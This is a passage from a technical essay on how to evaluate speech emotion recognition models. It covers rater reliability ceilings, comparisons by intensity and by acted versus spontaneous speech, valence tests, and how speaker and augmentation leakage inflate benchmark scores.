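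$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i^2}{s_{\text{sum}}^2}\right)$$

Suppose one rater gives five clips 0, 0, 1, 2 and 2, and another gives them 0, 1, 1, 1 and 2. The variances are 0.8 and 0.4, which add up to 1.2. The summed scores are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, with a variance of 2. Alpha is then 2 × (1 − 1.2/2), or 0.8. If the raters' scores were unrelated, the variance of the sum would equal the sum of the variances and alpha would be 0. If the raters tended to disagree, alpha would be negative.

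Across the whole benchmark, alpha is only 0.14. It tends to be higher for the emotions on which models do well, with a rank correlation of about 0.60 between alpha and average model score across the 40 emotions. But contentment ranks ninth in agreement and 38th in model score, and astonishment ranks 33rd in agreement and ninth in model score. The paper's discussion describes contentment as an emotion with substantial human disagreement, but its alpha of 0.197 is above the benchmark's overall figure.

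The paper also reports strong expert agreement on concentration in one place and substantial disagreement in another, and both could be true. Suppose two raters each hear concentration in 95% of the clips, and the exceptions are random. They will agree on about 90% of the clips, but their ratings will be uncorrelated and alpha will be 0. A model that correctly gave every clip a high score would have no correlation with the ratings either. If nearly all the concentration clips do sound concentrated, the average of 0.118 may reflect how similar the clips are more than how well the models perform.

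### The reliability ceiling

Disagreement between raters limits a model's correlation in a way that we can calculate. Let X be the average rating of a clip. It consists of T, the average that an unlimited number of similar raters would give, and E, the chance error that comes from having only a few. The reliability R is the share of the variance in X that comes from T. If E is unrelated to T and to the model's prediction P, the error adds to the spread of X without making X any easier or harder to predict. The correlation shrinks accordingly:

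$$\text{corr}(P, X) = \sqrt{R}\;\,\text{corr}(P, T) \le \sqrt{R}$$

Even a model that predicted T perfectly could not score higher than the square root of the reliability. If the reliability is 0.64, for example, the maximum score is 0.8.

Using alpha as the reliability gives these ceilings for EmoNet-Voice:

| Emotion | Alpha | Ceiling | Average of the models | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
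| Embarrassment | 0.272 | 0.52 | 0.585 | 0.678 |
| Contentment | 0.197 | 0.44 | 0.151 | 0.330 |
| Concentration | 0.103 | 0.32 | 0.118 | 0.262 |
| Astonishment | 0.021 | 0.14 | 0.456 | 0.487 |
| Awe | −0.127 | none | 0.275 | 0.332 |

Several of these results should be impossible. The average model exceeds the ceiling on about two thirds of the 35 emotions with a positive alpha. On embarrassment, the average model is above the ceiling and the best model is far above it. On astonishment, the correlation is three times the ceiling. Awe has no ceiling because its alpha is negative, yet six of the seven models have correlations of about 0.3 with the ratings. Noise would rarely produce a correlation above 0.12 on 300 clips.

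Sampling error doesn't explain this. The upper end of the 95% interval for embarrassment is an alpha of 0.368, which gives a ceiling of 0.61, still below the best model. The formula is for Pearson's correlation and the scores are Spearman's, but the two were nearly identical for most models on the benchmark as a whole. Most likely, alpha underestimates how reliable the ratings of embarrassment are. If the assumptions behind the formula hold, a correlation of 0.678 requires a reliability of at least 0.46, and alpha was only 0.272.

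Alpha assumes that the same raters score every clip, but in EmoNet-Voice the number and combination of raters varied from clip to clip. If one rater uses "strongly present" more freely than another, the difference can look like disagreement about the clips. The paper doesn't explain how the calculation handled changing raters or missing ratings.

A more serious problem is that most third ratings went to clips in which the first two raters had both heard the emotion. Suppose two raters always agree that the emotion is absent from half the clips, but each chooses "weakly" or "strongly" at random for the other half. Their alpha is 0.9 over all the clips, but 0 over the clips in which both heard the emotion, because only the random choice is left. Any calculation that relies on the third ratings therefore mainly uses clips that leave out the easiest agreement, which is about whether the emotion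 is present. This effect will differ in size between emotions, so even their ranking by alpha is uncertain.

Contentment is therefore the most suggestive case for a stereotype, though it is not conclusive. The raters agreed about it more than about most emotions, but the two GPT-4o models had correlations slightly below zero. EmpathicInsight-Voice Large reached 0.330, so something in the voice or the words does follow the ratings, and a lack of evidence in the recordings cannot fully explain the GPT-4o results. Those models could be relying on a stereotype of contentment, or they could have had too few examples of it in training. The correlations cannot separate these explanations.

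### Clips on which every rater agreed

The January 2026 revision of the EmoNet-Voice paper removes disagreement by using about 4,700 clips with unanimous ratings, and reports results of 95% on anger and 63% on telling sadness from distress. *Do They See What We See?*, a June 2025 post by Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, had already described this selection as 4,692 clips on which three independent raters chose the same intensity.

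According to the post, this rule gives "exceptional inter-rater reliability", but selecting clips for agreement guarantees agreement however poor the ratings are. If three raters each picked one of the three levels at random, they would all agree on about a ninth of the clips, or 1,400 out of 12,600, and those ratings would contain no information about emotion. The real raters surely did better than guessing, but agreement within the selected clips can't show by how much. Measuring that would require new raters to score the same clips.

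Unanimous clips are also poorly suited to detecting stereotypes. If a speaker expresses anger in a level voice and one of the three raters misses it, the clip is excluded. The remaining clips will mostly be clear, typical expressions, on which a model with a stereotype should do well. A model could therefore score 95% on these anger clips with or without a stereotype.

The figure for sadness and distress comes from a harder task because the two emotions are so similar. In the benchmark's list of terms, distress includes anguish and sadness includes despair. A model could confuse the two even if it handled quiet or unusual expressions of either one well. The 32-point gap between the two results therefore can't be used to measure how much low arousal reduces performance.

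### Ratings that would supply a ceiling

A usable ceiling requires the same number of raters for every clip, set before any of them answer. Ideally, the same people would rate all the clips for an emotion, and the clips would range from no trace of it to a strong expression. The tester can then calculate the reliability of the average rating separately for each emotion, and must correlate the models' predictions with that same average. If the raters scored some clips again a few weeks later, the tester could estimate how much of their disagreement comes from lasting differences in how they hear the emotion and how much from inconsistency.

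The number of raters matters because it moves the ceiling. If r is the reliability of a single rater, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k raters:

$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

If individual raters correlate with each other at r = 0.2, the average of two raters' scores has a reliability of 0.33, which limits a model's correlation with that average to 0.58. Averaging five raters' scores for the same voices raises the reliability to 0.56 and the limit to 0.75. A model that predicts the average listener can agree with the average better than any one listener does. Agreement between individual people is therefore not an upper limit on model performance, although Schuhmann and colleagues suggest it might be.

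*VoiceNet*, a later benchmark from the same group, comes closer to this design. It applies the 40 emotions to real speech, and three psychology experts rated nearly all of its 7,988 pairs of a clip and an emotion. Their agreement on whether the emotion was present was still very low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.086 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). At that level, two experts would agree on roughly 55% of the pairs, compared with about 50% by chance. EmoNet-Voice's rule for third ratings therefore probably does not fully explain its low agreement.

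The researchers scored both the experts and the models by balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall on "present" pairs and recall on "absent" pairs. Guessing gives 0.5. The experts scored 0.562 against one another and 0.572 when each was compared with the rest. The best model, VoiceCLAP-Large, scored 0.702 against the majority vote. Part of its lead comes from predicting a majority instead of an individual. It also benefited from a separate cut-off for each emotion, which the researchers chose using the same labels they scored it on.

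Correlations avoid the problem of cut-offs. If kappa is treated as a rough estimate of a single rater's reliability, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.22 for three raters, which puts the ceiling on a model's correlation with their ratings at about 0.47. VoiceCLAP-Large has an average correlation of 0.37 with the share of experts who heard the emotion, or about four fifths of that ceiling. This rough calculation suggests that stereotypes could be lowering its average score by only a fairly small amount. However, the kappa comes from all 40 emotions together, so the ceiling for contentment could be well above or below the ceiling for anger.

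## Comparing strong with weak, acted with spontaneous, and equally energetic emotions

Schuhmann and colleagues found some of the lowest scores for subtle, low-arousal emotions such as concentration, but concentration differs from an emotion like anger in much more than subtlety. A fairer test varies the subtlety and keeps as much else as possible the same, for example by comparing strong and weak expressions of one emotion, or acted and spontaneous speech. Testers can also compare two equally energetic emotions that differ in valence to see whether a model detects anything beyond energy.

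### The same emotion at different strengths

Two common corpora, RAVDESS and CREMA-D, record how strongly the actor meant to express the emotion. In RAVDESS, each of the 24 actors spoke two sentences, "Kids are talking by the door" and "Dogs are sitting by the door", in seven emotions, twice at normal intensity and twice at strong intensity. Each emotion therefore has 96 clips at each level, with the same speakers and words in both sets. CREMA-D has three levels, but only for one of its 12 sentences, according to Livingstone and Russo (2018) in *The Ryerson Audio-Visual Database of Emotional Speech and Song (RAVDESS)*. *Multimodal Sentiment Analysis based on Video and Audio Inputs* (2024) reports that 81.7% of CREMA-D's clips have no specified level. That leaves about 1,360 clips, or roughly 90 for each of the five non-neutral emotions at each level.

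Model results for each level are hard to find, but human results exist. Livingstone and Russo had ten people judge each RAVDESS recording, choosing from eight emotions or "none of these". When they heard only the voice, they recognised the intended emotion this often:

| Emotion | Normal intensity | Strong intensity | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 59% | 91% | 32 |
| Sadness | 34% | 62% | 28 |
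| Happiness | 29% | 44% | 15 |
| Fear | 59% | 73% | 14 |
| Surprise | 62% | 74% | 12 |
| Disgust | 50% | 54% | 4 |
| Calm | 79% | 75% | −4 |

A model that finds 95% of the strong angry clips and 63% of the normal ones has therefore lost no more than people do. A stereotype becomes a plausible explanation only when the model loses more than listeners. If M is the model's recall and H is the listeners', then

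$$\text{excess loss} = (M_{\text{strong}} - M_{\text{normal}}) - (H_{\text{strong}} - H_{\text{normal}})$$

A model with recalls of 95% and 45% loses 50 points, 18 more than the listeners. This measure is crude when scores are close to 0% or 100%, because they can't move much further in that direction. Comparing individual clips is safer. Livingstone and Russo published the listeners' accuracy for every file, so a tester can pick strong and normal clips that people recognised equally well and check whether the model does too. New listeners should confirm the selection, because with only ten ratings per clip, some clips will seem clear by chance.

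The labels in RAVDESS also depend on the actors' faces. Raters recognised happiness at normal intensity 80% of the time with sound and video, but only 29% from the voice alone. A model that misses most of these clips when given only the voice may do no worse than a person. CREMA-D has separate ratings from people who heard only the voice, but *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) notes that many earlier studies used ratings of the sound and video together, or did not specify which they used.

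Even the normal clips in RAVDESS are fairly clear portrayals. Livingstone and Russo kept the two takes that best conveyed the intended emotion and intensity. Listeners rated the emotional strength of the voice-only clips on a five-point scale, giving the normal ones an average of 3.1 and the strong ones 3.7. A model could do equally well on normal and strong clips and still miss faint expressions.

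Listeners usually recognise emotions more easily when they are expressed more intensely, but not at the highest intensities. *Interpreting the Intensity of Vocal Emotions Across Cultures* reports that Juslin and Laukka found strong vocal emotions easier to recognise than weak ones, in an experiment with only two intensity levels. Holz and colleagues found that listeners named emotions least accurately at peak intensity. At that level, listeners even struggled to tell positive emotions from negative ones, choosing a positive emotion for only 54% of the positive sounds, barely more than the 50% expected from guessing.

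Anger was among the emotions that listeners found harder to name at peak intensity, which suggests a way to detect a loudness shortcut. A model that relies on loudness should keep getting better at recognizing anger as intensity rises, so it would do better than listeners on peak anger and worse than them on mild anger. Doing worse only on mild anger could have other causes, such as too few mild examples in training.

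In *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025), several models, like people, gave higher intensity ratings to the strong versions of RAVDESS videos. But these models saw the actors' faces, and a model can rate strength correctly without recognising the emotion in a weak expression.

*Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026) compares people and models on subtle speech. Ten people judged 100 excerpts, half in a frustrated voice and half in a neutral one. They were right 65.3% of the time, while the models were right on 48 to 50 of the same excerpts, no better than guessing.

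Accuracy here combines two things, namely how well someone can distinguish frustration from neutral speech and how readily they answer "frustrated". The listeners gave that answer for 55.8% of the frustrated excerpts (hits) and 25.2% of the neutral ones (false alarms). Signal detection theory separates the two using z, which converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve:

$$d' = z(\text{hits}) - z(\text{false alarms}), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{hits}) + z(\text{false alarms})\right]$$

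For these listeners, z is 0.146 for hits and −0.668 for false alarms, so d′ is 0.81 and c is 0.26. A d′ of 0 would mean guessing, and a positive c means reluctance to answer "frustrated". Testers should also calculate both for models, because audio models often default to "neutral". In the benchmark by Debaupte and colleagues, the models answered "neutral" 45% of the time, although one seventh of the clips were neutral. A model with this bias can miss weak expressions of every emotion without having a stereotype of any of them.

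The listeners' success shows that the excerpts contained some evidence of frustration. Listeners also rated the frustrated voice as more intense than the neutral one in 88% of the items. The models may have failed because their training included too few examples of mild frustration. To show that subtlety caused the failure, a tester would also need the same models' scores on open frustration.

Intensity tests can miss a stereotype because a weak expression may still be typical and an intense one unusual. This problem is easy to overlook with synthetic clips, which can match the voice and words exactly. In *Speaker-agnostic Emotion Vector for Cross-speaker Emotion Intensity Control* (2025), a system generated the same sentence at three intensity settings, and listeners sorted the versions by strength. If such a control only adds more or less of one typical pattern, the weak version still follows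 the stereotype, and a model that has learned the stereotype may pass the test.

### Actors and other speakers

In 2011, before today's speech encoders, Björn Schuller and colleagues compared ways of selecting training clips for systems that would be tested on other corpora. They found that choosing more prototypical clips could improve how well the systems recognized arousal. Training on such clips can therefore raise a system's average score even if the system learns little about unusual expressions.

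Emotion recognition systems can be much less accurate on other speakers than on actors. In *MAJIC*, Srivastava, Bhavnani and colleagues (2026) report that an existing audio system was right on about 85% of clips from actors and 65% of clips from other people. The accuracy of a system that also used the words fell from 88% to 44%. The actors' pitch and jitter varied over a much wider range. Their vowel resonances also formed distinct patterns for different emotions, while those of the other speakers overlapped.

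However, the non-actors expressed emotions on request, so their speech was not spontaneous. The two sets also had different speakers, and probably different sentences and recording conditions. Some participants spoke the same phrases in several emotions, which may be why the system that used words performed so much worse.

The non-actors may also have conveyed the emotions less clearly. Livingstone and Russo cite a study in which listeners recognised actors' vocal expressions only marginally better than other people's. If that was also true here, the models' 20-point loss was much larger than a listener's would have been. Srivastava and colleagues' own system reached 93% on their recordings, so the expressions did differ consistently. But the system also used a motion sensor near the jaw and some training data from each user, so the result does not show that sound alone was enough to tell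 the emotions apart.

Speech described as spontaneous is not always harder for models than scripted speech. In *Learning Spontaneity to Improve Emotion Recognition in Speech*, Mangalam and Guha (2017) trained a support vector machine on acoustic features from IEMOCAP. It correctly classified 73.0% of the improvised speech but only 56.8% of the scripted speech. They call the improvised speech spontaneous, but actors performed both kinds, so the comparison is between two kinds of acting.

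Part of that gap could come from different mixes of emotions in the scripted and improvised clips. Overall, the system scored 77% on sadness and 37% on joy. Suppose it recognised each emotion equally well in both kinds of speech, but half of the scripted clips were joyful and half of the improvised ones were sad, with the other three emotions sharing the rest equally. Its accuracy would be 53% on the scripted clips and 67% on the improvised ones. Averaging recall across the emotions, instead of using accuracy, would remove this effect.

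Mangalam and Guha also built a system that detected whether speech was scripted or improvised, then used a separate emotion recogniser for each. Accuracy rose to 64.2% on scripted speech and 74.0% on improvised speech. This may mean that emotions sound different when actors follow a script. But each recogniser also learns which emotions are common in its own kind of speech, which could explain some of the gain.

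Class frequency also matters in natural speech. *Benchmarking Open-Source Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Mandarin Spine Clinic Consultations* (2026) tested three models on 65 samples from real consultations. The models were right 56% to 64% of the time on the 39 samples with better rater agreement, and 54% to 58% of the time on the other 26. When the scoring gave rare emotions more weight, the results fell to 29% on the first group and 16% to 17% on the second. Much of the models' accuracy therefore came from the common labels.

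All three models were wrong on the same 24 samples. The models may share a stereotype, but poor labels or ambiguous voices would also make them fail together. Two of the models were right and wrong on the same samples, so they hardly count as separate evidence. With so few samples, these results can illustrate the problem but can't measure it precisely.

A better comparison would start with recordings of natural conversations and have the speakers return later to act out their own sentences with the same emotion, in the same room and with the same microphone. New listeners would rate both versions from the sound alone, and the tester would keep only pairs with the same label and similar listener agreement and intensity. This design would hold the speaker, words and class frequencies constant. With existing corpora such as CREMA-D and MSP-Podcast, a tester can use listeners' labels for both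 and match clips for emotion and agreement, but the speakers, sentences and recording conditions will still differ.

### Energetic emotions with different valence

Anger and happiness are both energetic, so a model that detects only arousal will confuse them. In *Speech Emotion Recognition Across Languages* (2026), anger raised maximum pitch by 3.46 units compared with neutral speech, and happiness raised it by 3.74, each with a standard error of 0.83. Maximum pitch therefore helps distinguish either emotion from neutral speech but does little to tell them apart. Variation in loudness within a clip did not differ significantly between emotions in any of the three languages.

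Listeners may rely partly on voice quality to judge valence. *Do nonlinear vocal phenomena signal negative valence or high emotion intensity?* describes an experiment that added roughness to ambiguous gasps, moans, roars and screams without changing their pitch, loudness or duration. For about a third of the sounds, listeners' judgement changed from positive to negative. The sounds contained no words, so roughness may matter less in ordinary speech.

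Scores for valence can be misleading when one valence is more common. Debaupte and colleagues grouped their emotions as positive, neutral or negative, leaving out surprise. The models averaged 49.2% accuracy, compared with 35.1% on the original seven categories, and the researchers concluded that valence was easier to recognize. But four of the six remaining emotions were negative, so always answering "negative" would score 67%, slightly above the best model's 66.2%.

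On the same benchmark, the models labelled angry clips neutral in 79 of 240 decisions. Confusing anger with happiness, in either direction, was not among the eight most common errors, so it does not appear to be the main problem. The models did confuse some energetic emotions, calling surprised clips happy 58 times.

Ma, Cui and King (2026), in *SpeechSense*, test a closer pair, "impatient" and "passionate", as part of a set of eight attitudes. Someone could say "We can't wait another decade" in either way. Ma and colleagues describe passionate speech as having a wide, changing pitch range, and impatient speech as having clipped words, abrupt stops and a rigid rhythm. They used a commercial speech generator to produce 1,522 training clips and, after filtering, 669 test clips. The models learned from the training clips and then had to choose one of the eight attitudes:

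| Model | Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Audio | 57.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | Audio | 54.9% |
| Whisper | Audio | 45.4% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | Audio | 44.5% |
| HuBERT | Audio | 44.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Text only | 26.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct-7B | Text only | 25.3% |
| Guessing | None | 12.5% |

The two audio language models did better overall than the speech encoders, and Ma and colleagues report a substantial advantage on "impatient" and "passionate". They suggest that understanding language helps models distinguish valence when emotions have similar energy. The encoders matched or beat the language models on "nervous", which has more distinctive acoustic cues, such as an unsteady, raised pitch.

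The words could explain some of the language models' advantage. Ma and colleagues argue that the text carries no learnable information about the attitude, but the best text-only model scored 26.8%, more than twice what guessing would give. Chance would almost never produce that score on 669 clips. One likely reason is that a language model wrote a separate set of 120 sentences for each attitude. It was told to keep them neutral and avoid emotional words, but the topics or phrasing could still have differed. A different language model wrote the training sentences, so any differences that raised the score must have appeared in both the training and test sentences.

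The text-only result is about 14 points above guessing, and the best audio language model is about 12 points ahead of the best encoder. Words could therefore account for the gap, but this does not prove that they do. The encoders, especially Whisper, can use the words too. The models differ in size and training method, so the language models may also be better at using tone of voice.

Testing this requires the same voice saying the same sentence in both attitudes. To meet the sensitivity requirement, the model must score the impatient version higher for impatience. A model that relies only on the words and speaker will give both versions the same score and can do no better than guess. Differences in wording could not explain the language models' advantage if they kept all of it on these pairs, but would be the likely source if they lost it.

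The pairs should also have equal loudness and similar arousal ratings from listeners. Ma and colleagues describe the two attitudes as similar in energy, but one version in any given pair may be louder or faster. Rhythm is harder to match because clipped delivery is part of what makes the speech sound impatient. A model could pass by learning that rhythm alone, so the test also needs smooth, slow speech that listeners still recognise as impatient.

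Selecting clips by agreement could remove those cases. At least three people judged each of the original 960 SpeechSense clips, and Ma and colleagues kept 623 by majority vote. They kept another 46 without a majority because at least one person had chosen the intended attitude. A tester who wants to find stereotypes should keep clips that range from typical to atypical, collect more ratings for the disputed ones, and report both the model's and the listeners' accuracy for each part of that range.

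## Splitting the data so that speakers and recordings do not give the answer away

A model may recognise an actor's quiet anger only because its training data included the same actor's quiet anger. Researchers call this data leakage, meaning that information about the test clips reaches the model before the test. Leakage can raise scores on weak and unusual expressions as easily as on typical ones, which would hide the model's reliance on acoustic stereotypes. Testers should therefore rule out leakage before comparing strong with weak expressions, or acted with spontaneous speech.

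### Speakers, sentences and sessions

Many researchers shuffle the clips, train on about 80% of them and test on the rest. RAVDESS has two takes of each combination of actor, sentence, emotion and intensity, so after this split, about 80% of the test clips have their other take in the training data. A model could classify these clips correctly by finding the most similar training clip, even if it had learned nothing about how other people express the emotion.

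A speaker-independent split keeps every clip of a test speaker out of training. In small corpora, researchers usually repeat the training and testing with different splits so that each speaker is in the test set once. For IEMOCAP, the standard partitions in *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* use three of the five recording sessions for training, one for tuning and one for testing.

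The two actors in an IEMOCAP session should be on the same side of the split. As *EMO-SUPERB* (2024) explains, a clip cut from a dialogue often includes some of the partner's speech, so training on one actor exposes the model to the other's voice. About half of earlier IEMOCAP studies split the recordings at random, without separating speakers. *Designing and Evaluating Speech Emotion Recognition Systems* (Antoniou, Katsamanis and colleagues, 2023) recommends testing on one speaker, tuning on another and training on the other eight. This keeps the test speaker's voice out of training only if the tuning speaker is the test speaker's partner.

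The next step is to hold out sentences as well as speakers. Pepino, Riera and colleagues (2024), in *Fusion approaches for emotion recognition from speech using acoustic and text-based features*, compared three ways of splitting IEMOCAP: at random, by speaker, and by speaker and script. Random splits inflated the scores of an audio-only model, but holding out scripts as well as speakers made little difference compared with holding out speakers alone. A text model still scored far too high when only speakers were held out, because different pairs of actors had performed the same scripts. With both held out, the two models had almost the same average recall, 56.0% for audio and 55.2% for text, although text models had scored much higher than audio models in earlier studies.

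Speech encoders and audio language models can use the words too, so they need the stricter split. In *What Do Classifiers Actually Learn?*, Meyer, Buschermöhle and Fingscheidt (2018) found that a minor change to the split of a popular emotion database lowered their classifier's accuracy by about 55 points. They concluded that it had learned the linguistic content instead of the emotions. *Effect of different splitting criteria on the performance of speech emotion recognition* (2022) likewise found that new sentences were harder for models than new speakers. The effect of the sentences probably depends on how many the corpus has and how closely each one is tied to an emotion.

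EMO-DB has only ten sentences. *Beyond Acoustic Emotion Recognition* (2026) reports that all the actors in the corpus put longer pauses into the sad versions and delivered the angry ones in a staccato rhythm. A model that uses these rhythms is not necessarily taking a shortcut, because they are part of how the actors expressed the emotions. But it could learn a separate rhythm for each of the ten sentences and fail on an eleventh. The paper describes a genuine test on new sentences as impossible with this corpus. A limited test is possible, though it wastes a lot of data. If a tester holds out two of the ten speakers and two of the ten sentences, only about 4% of the clips, or 21 of the original 535, combine a new speaker with a new sentence. Another 32% have either a new speaker or a new sentence, but not both, and must be left out of both training and testing. Rotating through all 25 combinations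 would test every clip once.

Recording sessions can also give the answer away. If a sound engineer turned the microphone down whenever an actor was about to shout, the background hiss would be quieter in angry clips from every actor, including those the model had never heard. Holding out whole sessions, rooms or, for podcasts, programmes can expose this shortcut if the engineer's habit differs between them. Splitting the data cannot expose it if every session has the same fault, nor does it help if the test clips were in the model's pretraining data.

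### Normalisation and augmentation

Information can also leak when researchers prepare the data. Normalisation rescales each acoustic cue x using a mean m and a standard deviation s:

$$x' = \frac{x-m}{s}$$

The tester should calculate m and s from the training clips alone and apply them unchanged to the test clips. *Beyond Accuracy: What Are Speech Emotion Recognition Models Learning?* (Baah-Mensah and Owusu, 2026) points to a published system that scored 75.7% on RAVDESS with the same m and s for everyone and 84.3% with separate values for each speaker. The test speakers were new in both cases, so the extra 8.6 points came from the normalisation.

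Suppose a speaker's calm clips average 60 decibels and their angry clips average 70. If the test set contains equal numbers of each, the speaker's mean is 65, so angry clips are usually above it and calm clips below, however loud the speaker's voice naturally is. This is why comparing each clip with the speaker's mean helps so much. But a caller who is angry throughout a call would have a mean of 70, and no clip would stand out. The higher score is therefore realistic only for a system that already has a balanced sample of each person's speech.

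Augmentation adds altered copies of the training clips, for example with noise, a shifted pitch or a different speed. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021) warns against doing this before the split, because altered copies of training clips can end up in the test set. If a researcher makes just three altered copies of each clip and then splits everything 80:20 at random, more than 99% of the test items will have another version of the same recording in the training data.

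### An audit of five papers

Baah-Mensah and Owusu measured how much of the published performance remains when the test speakers are new. They took seven model configurations from five papers and ran each one twice on RAVDESS, EMO-DB and SAVEE. In one run, they used the common random split, in which training and test data share speakers, along with the paper's own augmentation. In the other, they kept the test speakers out of training, tuned on a third set of speakers, and took the normalisation values from the training data.

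Accuracy fell in all 21 comparisons, by 6.9 to 63.1 percentage points. The runs with shared speakers came close to many of the published scores. For example, one group of models scored 92.2% on EMO-DB, where the published score was 91.9%. But the same models scored 83.3% on RAVDESS, where the published average was 94.0%, possibly because the paper had left out some training settings.

The audit summarises each pair of runs in two ways, where A is accuracy:

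$$\text{gap} = A_{\text{shared}} - A_{\text{new}}, \qquad \text{retention} = \frac{A_{\text{new}}}{A_{\text{shared}}}$$

EmoFormer, a network trained from scratch, scored 89.07% on SAVEE when the training and test sets shared speakers and 29.58% when the test speakers were new, a gap of 59.49 points and a retention of 33.2%. A system built on a frozen wav2vec 2.0 encoder, whose weights stay fixed during emotion training, scored 96.79% on EMO-DB with shared speakers and 89.91% with new ones, a gap of 6.88 points and a retention of 92.9%.

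Retention understates a collapse because guessing among seven emotions already gives an average recall of 14.3%. Subtracting that figure from the average recall in both runs shows how much of the performance above chance remained. By this measure, EmoFormer retained only 17% on SAVEE, and the wav2vec 2.0 system retained 87% on EMO-DB.

Testing on new speakers can also reverse the ranking of two models. On RAVDESS, a convolutional network scored 84.7% and a recurrent one 74.2% in the usual test, where the training and test sets share speakers. On new speakers, the convolutional network scored 36.9% and the recurrent one 52.1%.

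### Did the models memorise speakers?

The design of acted corpora counts against Baah-Mensah and Owusu's conclusion that most of the published performance on them comes from recognising speakers, not emotions. Each actor recorded every emotion, so a model that identified every speaker perfectly but learned nothing else could only guess the emotion.

Memorising speakers works better when each person has only one label. In *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied recordings of 189 people, each interviewed once and classed as depressed or not. They kept the 714 test segments and the number of training segments (5,117) fixed, and changed only whether 714 of the training segments came from the test speakers. A fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 model classified 97.65% of the test segments correctly when its training data included the test speakers, and 58.74% when it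 did not. About 70% of the participants were not depressed, so always answering "not depressed" would probably have scored higher than 58.74%. The model could also identify the 38 test speakers with 90.95% accuracy.

In acted corpora, a familiar voice helps only in combination with something else, and the audit's two runs differed in more than the speakers. With shared speakers, the audited papers' augmentation put altered versions of the same recordings into both training and test data. With new speakers, the researchers augmented only the training clips. Three of the seven configurations made no altered copies, which gives a rough way to see how much the copies matter:

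| Average gap, in points | RAVDESS | EMO-DB | SAVEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four configurations with altered copies | 42.5 | 35.6 | 59.2 |
| Three configurations without | 16.6 | 11.4 | 26.3 |

On each corpus, every configuration with altered copies had a larger gap than every configuration without them. The two groups also differ in other ways, since three of the four configurations with copies are variants of one design and one of the three without copies uses a pretrained encoder. Still, the pattern suggests that copies of the test clips cause a large part of the biggest gaps.

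EmoFormer also fell on a fourth corpus, EARS, from 80.43% to 49.55%, and Baah-Mensah and Owusu take this as evidence that the drop is not limited to small corpora. However, they used only 749 clips from 107 speakers in seven emotions, which is one clip per speaker per emotion if the clips are evenly spread. The model would then have had no other recording of a test speaker sounding angry, for example, but it could have trained on altered copies of the test clip itself. Those copies seem the most likely source of most of the 31-point gap.

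Altered copies can't be the whole explanation, because the configurations without them also lost accuracy. A model can also learn how particular people express emotions. Ihori, Yamane and colleagues (2025), in *Few-shot Personalization via In-Context Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition*, recorded 800 Japanese speakers acting seven emotions, with 50 clips of each. On speakers outside the training data, their model's accuracy rose from 66.4% to 75.7% when it was given one labelled clip of the speaker in each emotion. With four labelled clips, accuracy was 73.8%, and most of the gain remained (72.6%) when none of the four expressed the emotion the model had to recognise.

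Using a speaker's habits in this way is not an objectionable shortcut, since people also understand a friend's voice better than a stranger's. It may matter most for valence, because *Unsupervised Personalization of an Emotion Recognition System* (2022) reports that the vocal cues for valence vary between speakers. The nine-point gain is much smaller than EmoFormer's 59-point loss on SAVEE, but a random split gives a model many more than seven clips of each speaker.

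SAVEE also has only four speakers. With one for testing and one for tuning, two remain for training (the audit's text gives three, but its table of splits implies two). Two men are too few for a model to learn how much anger varies from person to person, so poor performance on a third could come from too little variety in training, even if the model never used identity. The gap depends on more than the number of speakers, though, since the average gaps were smaller on EMO-DB, with eight training speakers, than on RAVDESS, with 19.

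The gaps are also smaller on IEMOCAP. In the tables compiled by Antoniou and colleagues, four systems were tested both on speakers who also appear in the training data and on new speakers, and each scores 6 to 7 points lower on new speakers. One HuBERT system drops from 79.6% to 73.0%. Some of the paired results also differ in the number of training speakers, but the losses are far smaller than the 30 to 60 points that the augmented models lost in the audit.

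Baah-Mensah and Owusu suggest that the wav2vec 2.0 system lost little because its frozen vectors contain little information about the speaker. Yeh and colleagues' results contradict this, since they could identify the speaker 95.94% of the time from the vectors of a frozen wav2vec 2.0 encoder. Yet the depression classifier that used those vectors reached only 76.75% accuracy on familiar speakers, so vectors can contain a speaker's identity without the classifier fully using it. The emotion system may have lost little because it had no altered copies to exploit, or because pretraining had already taught the encoder useful features.

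### Conditions that would separate the causes

A tester can separate these causes by removing one advantage at a time. The unaltered test clips and the number of training clips should stay the same throughout, as in the experiment by Yeh and colleagues.

| Training data | What the drop from the previous row measures |
|---|---|
| Test speakers included, with altered copies of the test clips | |
| Test speakers included, without those copies | Help from altered copies |
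| Test speakers included, but saying only other sentences | Help from near-identical takes |
| Test speakers replaced by the same number of others | Help from knowing the speaker's voice and habits |
| Fewer speakers, with more clips from each | Help from a variety of speakers |

*ShiftySpeech* (2025), which studied the different task of detecting synthetic speech, provides a template for the last row. It increased the number of training speakers from one to ten while keeping the total number of clips the same. On one dataset, the error rate fell from 3.52% with one speaker to 1.34% with four, and adding more speakers helped little. Emotion recognition may need many more than four speakers, because the model has to learn how people differ in expressing each emotion.

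One more condition would directly test whether a model relies on speaker identity. The tester trains the model on a speaker's calm, sad and happy clips and holds out all the angry ones for testing. A model that relies on identity will learn that this person is never angry, so it will miss their anger more often than if it had not been trained on their speech. A model that uses the other clips only to learn the person's normal voice should recognise their anger more often than it would without those clips.

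Results for each speaker are also more informative than one average. *Modeling speech emotion with label variance and analyzing performance across speakers* (2025) describes a model that performed well overall but had an average recall above 0.75 for fewer than 10% of speakers, and above 0.5 for about 60%. The low-scoring speakers may convey emotions less clearly. But if listeners recognize their emotions as well as those of other speakers, the model may work only for people who express emotions in the typical way, as the stereotype explanation predicts.

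### When background noise predicts the diagnosis

Holding out speakers does not remove clues in the recordings themselves. The clearest evidence comes from medical speech research. *SpeechDx* (2026) lists differences in recording conditions and equipment among the main reasons very few medical speech systems have reached clinics.

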